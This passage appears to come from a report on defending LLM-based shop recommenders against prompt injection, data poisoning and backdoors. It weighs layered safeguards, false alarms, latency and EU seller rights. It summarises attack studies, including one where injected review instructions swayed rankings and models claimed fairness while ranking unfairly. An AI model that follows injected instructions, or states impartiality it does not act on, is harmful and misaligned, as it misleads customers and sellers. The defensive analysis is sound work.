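Defenders of layering reply, reasonably, that stopping the attack is only part of the job. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident normally happens only if the holes line up. It points out that nuclear safety depends on surveillance and emergency response as well as reliable operation. Surveillance and emergency response are useful because they are designed for cases where something else has failed.

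In the kettle shop, faster detection can make up for a combined miss rate four times as high. Suppose each manipulated listing that gets through appears in ten extra lists an hour until staff stop it. If the filter and the ranker fail together and let through 160 of the 1,000 listings, but monitoring stops them after two hours, the total is 3,200 extra lists. If the two safeguards fail independently and let through only 40, but staff check once a day, the total is 9,600.

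This works only when the harm grows over time and the shop can undo it, which isn't true of leaked addresses. The recovery layers can also fail together, because slow growth can escape both the exposure cap and the monitoring. Still, an attacker who has to write a convincing title, create believable purchases and keep growth slow has a harder task and gains less from it. The main drawback is that false alarms accumulate as the shop adds layers.

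### A factorial test of all five places

A factorial test, which tries every combination of safeguards instead of removing one at a time, would settle much of this. Five places, each either protected or not, give 2⁵ = 32 versions of the system. Researchers could then see what the input filter achieves alone, what it adds to each other safeguard, and whether the full stack is better than the best pair.

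The test needs only four trained versions of the recommender, because only development and third-party safeguards affect how the shop builds it. Researchers can switch the other three safeguards on and off in each version. Training every version three times with different random seeds would take 12 training runs and show how much the results vary by chance. If that is still too much work, researchers can test a well-chosen half of the 32 combinations and still measure the effect of each safeguard and each pair, provided that interactions among three or more are small.

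The attacks should come from every row of the coverage table, including poisoned data and a deliberately altered third-party model in a closed copy of the shop. The main outcome should be how much the target item's exposure rate changes from several runs without the attack, so that ordinary variation doesn't count as success. Researchers should also record how long each attack lasted and how many planted notes remained in memory, to capture the value of recovery.

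Suppose 90% of attacks succeed with no safeguards, and 18% succeed with either the filter or the ranker alone. Each lets through a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, so if they fail independently, 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.6% should succeed against both. A result near 3.6% would support multiplying the rates. A result of 14.4% would mean that the ranker misses 80% of the attacks that succeed against the filter alone, and the shop might do better to replace one of them with a different kind of safeguard.

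A test needs about 550 attacks per version to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a 4% success rate from an 8% one. Using the same attacks on every version should reduce that number, but a fixed set isn't enough. In a further round, attackers should know which safeguards are active and have the same time and number of queries against each version. Otherwise a stack might look best only because nobody had seriously tried to beat it.

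A shop that can't run the whole test can still measure how often its existing safeguards fail together. It can send known attacks through a private copy of the system and record every check's verdict, even after another check has caught the attack. It can then use the log to calculate the share of the filter's misses that the ranker also misses. This wouldn't measure what a different training process or supplier would have prevented, because those choices are already part of the system.

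## What safeguards cost honest sellers, users and operators

Each layer wrongly flags some honest listings, takes time and costs money. A shop that counted only missed attacks would overlook these burdens and keep adding layers, as long as any one of them could block a listing. One argument for stopping early is that the burdens keep growing while each new layer finds fewer attacks that the others missed. But a shop may still have reason to continue, because much of the burden comes from how it responds to a flag, and it can change that response without removing the layer.

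### How false alarms add up

Suppose three layers each wrongly flag 3% of honest listings and make their mistakes independently. An honest listing's chance of passing all three is 0.97³, or 91.3%. If any layer can block a listing, the shop blocks the other 8.7% of honest listings. For n layers with a false positive rate of f, the share of honest listings blocked is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, which is 14.1% for five layers at the same 3% rate.

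When the layers make the same mistakes, they flag fewer honest listings in total, although shared mistakes also help attackers. If all three layers flag the same honest listings, the total stays at 3%. The harm then falls on the same sellers every time, perhaps those who translate their titles by machine, and rechecking their listings with a similar layer won't help them.

The shop doesn't have to block a listing every time a layer flags it. The table compares five rules for handling flags across the shop's million items, 1,000 of which are manipulated. In this example, each layer catches 80% of manipulated listings and flags 3% of honest ones, and all errors are independent.

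| When the shop blocks | Honest listings blocked | Manipulated listings missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any layer flags | 87,200 | 8 |
| At least two layers flag | 2,600 | 104 |
| All three layers flag | 27 | 488 |
| The combined score is high | 2,600 | 27 |
| Two layers flag, or one flags and a slower check agrees | 6,900 | 18 |

Requiring all three layers to agree spares nearly every honest seller, but an attacker then has to beat only one layer.

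Combining scores works better than counting flags because it takes each layer's confidence into account, so a listing that narrowly passes all three layers can still look suspicious overall. The figure of 27 assumes that scores for honest and manipulated listings follow bell curves of equal width. A real shop would probably gain less, and would need labelled examples to put the scores on a common scale. Exact rules should stay outside the total, because good scores elsewhere shouldn't count in favour of a kettle that doesn't exist.

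In the last row, the slower check catches 90% of the manipulated listings it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It receives about 84,700 listings. At a minute each, these would take 1,400 hours to review, so a larger model would have to do most of the initial screening. After that screening, 10,000 edits a day would produce about 850 referrals, or 14 hours of human review a day.

A bad detector combined with a harsh rule can be worse than no defence. *SafeReview* (2026) tested this on language models that review scientific papers, by giving the lowest rating to every paper that an off-the-shelf detector flagged. The detector wrongly flagged 10.6% of honest papers and missed 88.1% of the attacks. The rank correlation used to judge the ratings fell from 0.414 to 0.270 when the defence was added. A stricter threshold cut false alarms to 8.2%, but the correlation was still only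 0.301. A shop that sends every flagged product to the bottom of the list is using the same rule, though these figures come from paper reviews rather than a recommender.

Filters that use crude word lists can also remove honest sellers' text. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) tested a filter that removes text containing signs of step-by-step reasoning. Its list includes "first", "next", "then" and "finally", so a seller who explained how to descale a kettle could lose the whole description.

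### The Injection Paradox

A language model can also penalise a seller while ranking without flagging anything, which leaves the seller no record to challenge. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave models 40 Korean-language documents about wireless earbuds and asked them to recommend two products. The target was the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3, a little-known product with competitive specifications. Paeng altered a blog review, one of the four documents that covered it.

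The experiment used four GPT models and three Claude models. It ran 50 or 100 trials per condition, more than 4,500 in all. The table shows how often the target ranked in the top two for four of the models.

| Model | Original review | Persuasion added | Injection added | Everything added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
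| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The persuasive version contained an emotional story, claims that the product was up to date and an unfounded claim that it was number one, but no instructions. The injection version kept the original review and added instructions to recommend the product, which made it about 10% longer. The last version combined these changes, added a sensational opening and was three times the original length.

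With the injection, GPT-4o-mini recommended the product more often, while Sonnet and Opus recommended it much less often. The other three GPT models, tested with a longer version of the injection, also recommended it more often. Opus never refused to answer. It mostly filled the places the product lost with well-known earbuds from Apple, Samsung and Sony, so a customer would see an ordinary list.

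To test whether Opus was ignoring the altered review, Paeng replaced it with a review of a different brand's earbuds. Opus then recommended the target in 28% of trials, compared with 8% with the injection and 0% with everything added. The altered review therefore did more harm than having no review at all, even with three untouched documents present. The evidence for Sonnet is weaker, because replacing the review gave 8%, the same as the injection.

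The penalty seems to apply to the brand the altered document is about. When the document was about Apple's earbuds, Opus recommended Apple in 42% of trials, down from 76%. It recommended Edifier in 46%, not significantly less than before. In a similar test with Samsung, Samsung's rate fell from 34% to 20%, which could be due to chance.

Paeng then tried to correct the problem by changing the prompt:

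| Addition to the prompt | Opus | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% |
| General warning about advertising and manipulation | 12% | 2% |
| Warning about injections | 20% | 6% |
| The same warning, plus a list of product criteria | 34% | 6% |
| The list of criteria alone | 36% | 22% |
| A worked example of fair treatment | 0% | 2% |
| Free reasoning before the ranking | 6% | 0% |
| A recorded verdict on injections before the ranking | 4% | 0% |
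| *No injection, original prompt* | *54%* | *26%* |

In the condition with a recorded verdict, Opus detected the injection in every trial. In 96% of trials it also stated that it would ignore the injection and judge the product fairly, but it recommended the product in only 4%. Asking for reasoning doesn't seem to explain the low rate, because Opus recommended the product in 72% of trials when it reasoned about the clean documents, although the prompt was somewhat different. A model's statement that it will be fair is therefore poor evidence that its ranking is fair.

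The most successful prompt was an instruction to judge the earbuds by noise cancelling, battery life, audio codec, water resistance and price, with no mention of injections. Even with this prompt, Opus remained 18 points below its clean rate.

With 50 trials, the clean rate of 54% could plausibly be from 40% to 67%, but chance can't explain a drop from 27 recommendations to four. The result may not apply more widely, because the experiment covered one type of product in one language, used a fixed set of documents, and tested model versions available in the first half of 2026. The cause is unknown. Paeng suggests that the model lowers its trust in the whole brand, but concedes that a simpler reaction to keywords would explain the results equally well.

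Warnings can also make a model easier to fool. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) tested twelve models with a warning to be careful with unfamiliar brands and to look for agreement between sources. The rate at which polluted web pages fooled the models rose by 10.5 percentage points overall, and by 32 points for smartphones. A shop should therefore test a warning before adding it, even though it costs almost nothing to run.

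### Punished for someone else's text

The altered document in the earbud experiment was a blog review, which a manufacturer normally neither writes nor controls. In the kettle shop, similar text could appear in a customer review or on a website that the search tool fetches. An overenthusiastic fan could cause the problem by trying to help, or a rival could cause it on purpose. Paeng presents sabotage by a rival as technically possible, not as something shown to work on a live service.

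Removing the injected text before the ranking might prevent this, though Paeng didn't test it. The injection was added to an otherwise unchanged review, so a filter that deleted exactly the added text would leave the model with the original documents, and Opus should return to about 54%. Dropping the whole review would probably give a result closer to the 28% from the replacement test, because the product would also lose an honest review.

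A real filter would sometimes leave a fragment behind, and that fragment could still trigger the penalty. A placeholder such as "suspicious text removed" might also trigger it, so the shop should compare placeholders with silent deletion. The shop should decide on any penalty separately, after staff have found out who wrote the text.

### Delay, expense and poorer recommendations

Measurements of delay in recommenders are scarce. The most useful come from Ning and colleagues, who timed eight defences on music data, including their own method, RETURN, which repairs customer histories. The table shows six of the eight, with the share of cases in which the right item was in the top five during an attack. That share was 1.4% during an attack with no defence, and 4.0% when there was no attack.

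| Defence | Seconds per recommendation | Right item in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 0.30 | 1.2% |
| Deleting three random items | 0.30 | 2.2% |
| Ten random deletions and a vote | 0.72 | 2.2% |
| Deleting the three least predictable items | 0.73 | 1.8% |
| RETURN | 0.86 | 2.7% |
| Rewriting the prompt with a language model | 1.23 | 1.8% |

Slower defences weren't reliably better. Deleting three random items did as well as repeating the process ten times, and better than rewriting the prompt, which took four times as long. RETURN did best, but the published fractions suggest there were about 1,090 test cases, which would mean it got only about 29 right, compared with about 24 for random deletion.

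Ning and colleagues don't report the time without any defence, but it is probably close to the 0.30 seconds with a safety instruction, which adds only a sentence. RETURN would then add about 0.56 seconds per list. For two million lists a day, that is 311 hours of extra computing, or about 13 more machines running day and night if each handles one request at a time.

The loss is more serious for customers with unaltered histories. On film data, RETURN reduced the share of these customers with the right item in their top five from 21.2% to 16.8%, or by about a fifth. With a different way of numbering the films, the loss was about a tenth. Ning and colleagues describe performance as almost maintained, which seems to understate the loss.

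RETURN raised accuracy by 7.4 points for customers with altered histories and lowered it by 4.4 points for the others. On these figures, average accuracy improves only if more than about 37% of customers have altered histories (7.4q > 4.4(1 − q), where q is their share). Few shops are likely to face that much manipulation, so it makes sense to repair only suspicious histories.

A crude defence can reduce accuracy far more than P-Scanner, which lowered it by about four points. In their backdoor study, Ning and colleagues tried deleting three random characters from item titles. On the music data, accuracy without triggered items fell from 50% to 13%, and the backdoor still worked in 75% of attacks. P-Scanner added very little delay because it can check titles before any customer makes a request.

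For recommenders that use web pages, *One Polluted Page Is Enough* found a similar trade-off. Filters on the finished answers worked, but the paper concludes that they "destroy utility". Putting more credible pages first discarded no legitimate recommendations, but it removed only 17% of the fake ones.

Some of the delays that safeguards cause have been measured only in other uses of language models. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) timed a defence for a system that detects phishing websites. Each site took 14.65 seconds on average, which is longer than a shopper would wait for a product recommendation. The defence's own processing took 3.08 of those seconds, not counting the time the model spent on its answer. Yang and colleagues give no running time or price for GuardAgent, and nobody appears to have published either for a recommender with safeguards in all five places.

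An operator can reduce the wait by running independent checks at the same time. Two checks of 0.4 and 0.7 seconds then delay the answer by 0.7 seconds instead of 1.1, although the computing bill stays the same.

### Three ways to describe a kettle

Some flags are hard to call right or wrong because people disagree about what sellers may write. *SCI-Defense* distinguishes three ways for a listing to win a language model's ranking: arguing that it is the best choice, inflating its relevance or certainty, and hiding an unnatural string. Arguments worked best in its tests, but arguing for a product is also a normal part of selling. Its detector caught these arguments with a false positive rate of 1.2%, which would still mean about 12,000 wrongly flagged listings in the kettle shop.

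Suppose a kettle seller writes, "Holds 1.7 litres, boils in three minutes, two-year guarantee." The platform can check most of this, and the customer can compare it with other kettles. The seller may still lose out by writing so plainly. In the earbud experiment, the persuasive review raised the target's rate with Sonnet from 26% to 70%, so an honest seller has a reason to write more like competitors.

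A second seller writes, "The kettle your mornings have been waiting for." To the seller this is ordinary advertising, and EU consumer law allows obvious exaggeration that isn't meant literally. A customer can discount the sentence when she reads it herself, but not when the assistant reads it for her and shows only a ranking. The platform should therefore keep boasts from affecting the ranking, for example by ranking from checked product fields, but it has no good reason to punish the seller.

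A third seller writes, "Officially Britain's quietest kettle", although nobody has tested it. The customer may pay more because of the false claim, and honest rivals lose sales. The platform has good grounds to remove the claim, but it could be wrong, since a seller making such a claim may have a test certificate that the platform hasn't seen. It can leave the listing up and hide the claim from the model while it asks for evidence. *SCI-Defense* likewise recommends adding a check of claims against the catalogue.

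One useful test is whether a change gives the customer a reason to choose the item or only affects the model. Hidden instructions and odd word substitutions fail this test, while a boast passes. The test doesn't settle every case, because a deceptive claim can also pass, by giving the customer a false reason.

### Reasons and appeals under EU law

If the kettle shop is a marketplace where other businesses sell to customers in the EU, a wrongly demoted seller has legal rights under the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. A platform that demotes a listing because it considers the content illegal or against its terms must give the seller a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts and the rule behind the decision, any use of automated tools, and how to challenge it.

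The seller can complain free of charge for at least six months, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. The seller can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding. The platform must explain the main parameters of its recommender in its terms. Small companies are generally exempt from the duties on complaints and recommender transparency, but they must still give reasons.

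The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since July 2020, adds duties that marketplaces owe to business sellers. A marketplace must describe the main ranking parameters and their relative importance, but it needn't publish its algorithms or details that would help people manipulate the results. Unless the marketplace is small, it must also handle complaints about technical problems and other conduct that affects a seller.

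In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing this regulation while keeping some provisions, including those on giving reasons and handling complaints, for a transitional period. The regulation still applies in December 2026 unless a repeal takes effect first. The duties in the Digital Services Act don't depend on this regulation.

These rights work better for deliberate demotions than for the kind in the earbud experiment. When a model replaces one brand with another, the platform hasn't decided that anyone broke a rule, so the duty to give reasons probably doesn't apply. The seller can still complain, but the platform may not know what happened. It can find out by rerunning saved requests with and without the suspicious passage. If the kettle reappears in the lists without the passage, staff can tell the seller why it disappeared and keep the passage away from the model.
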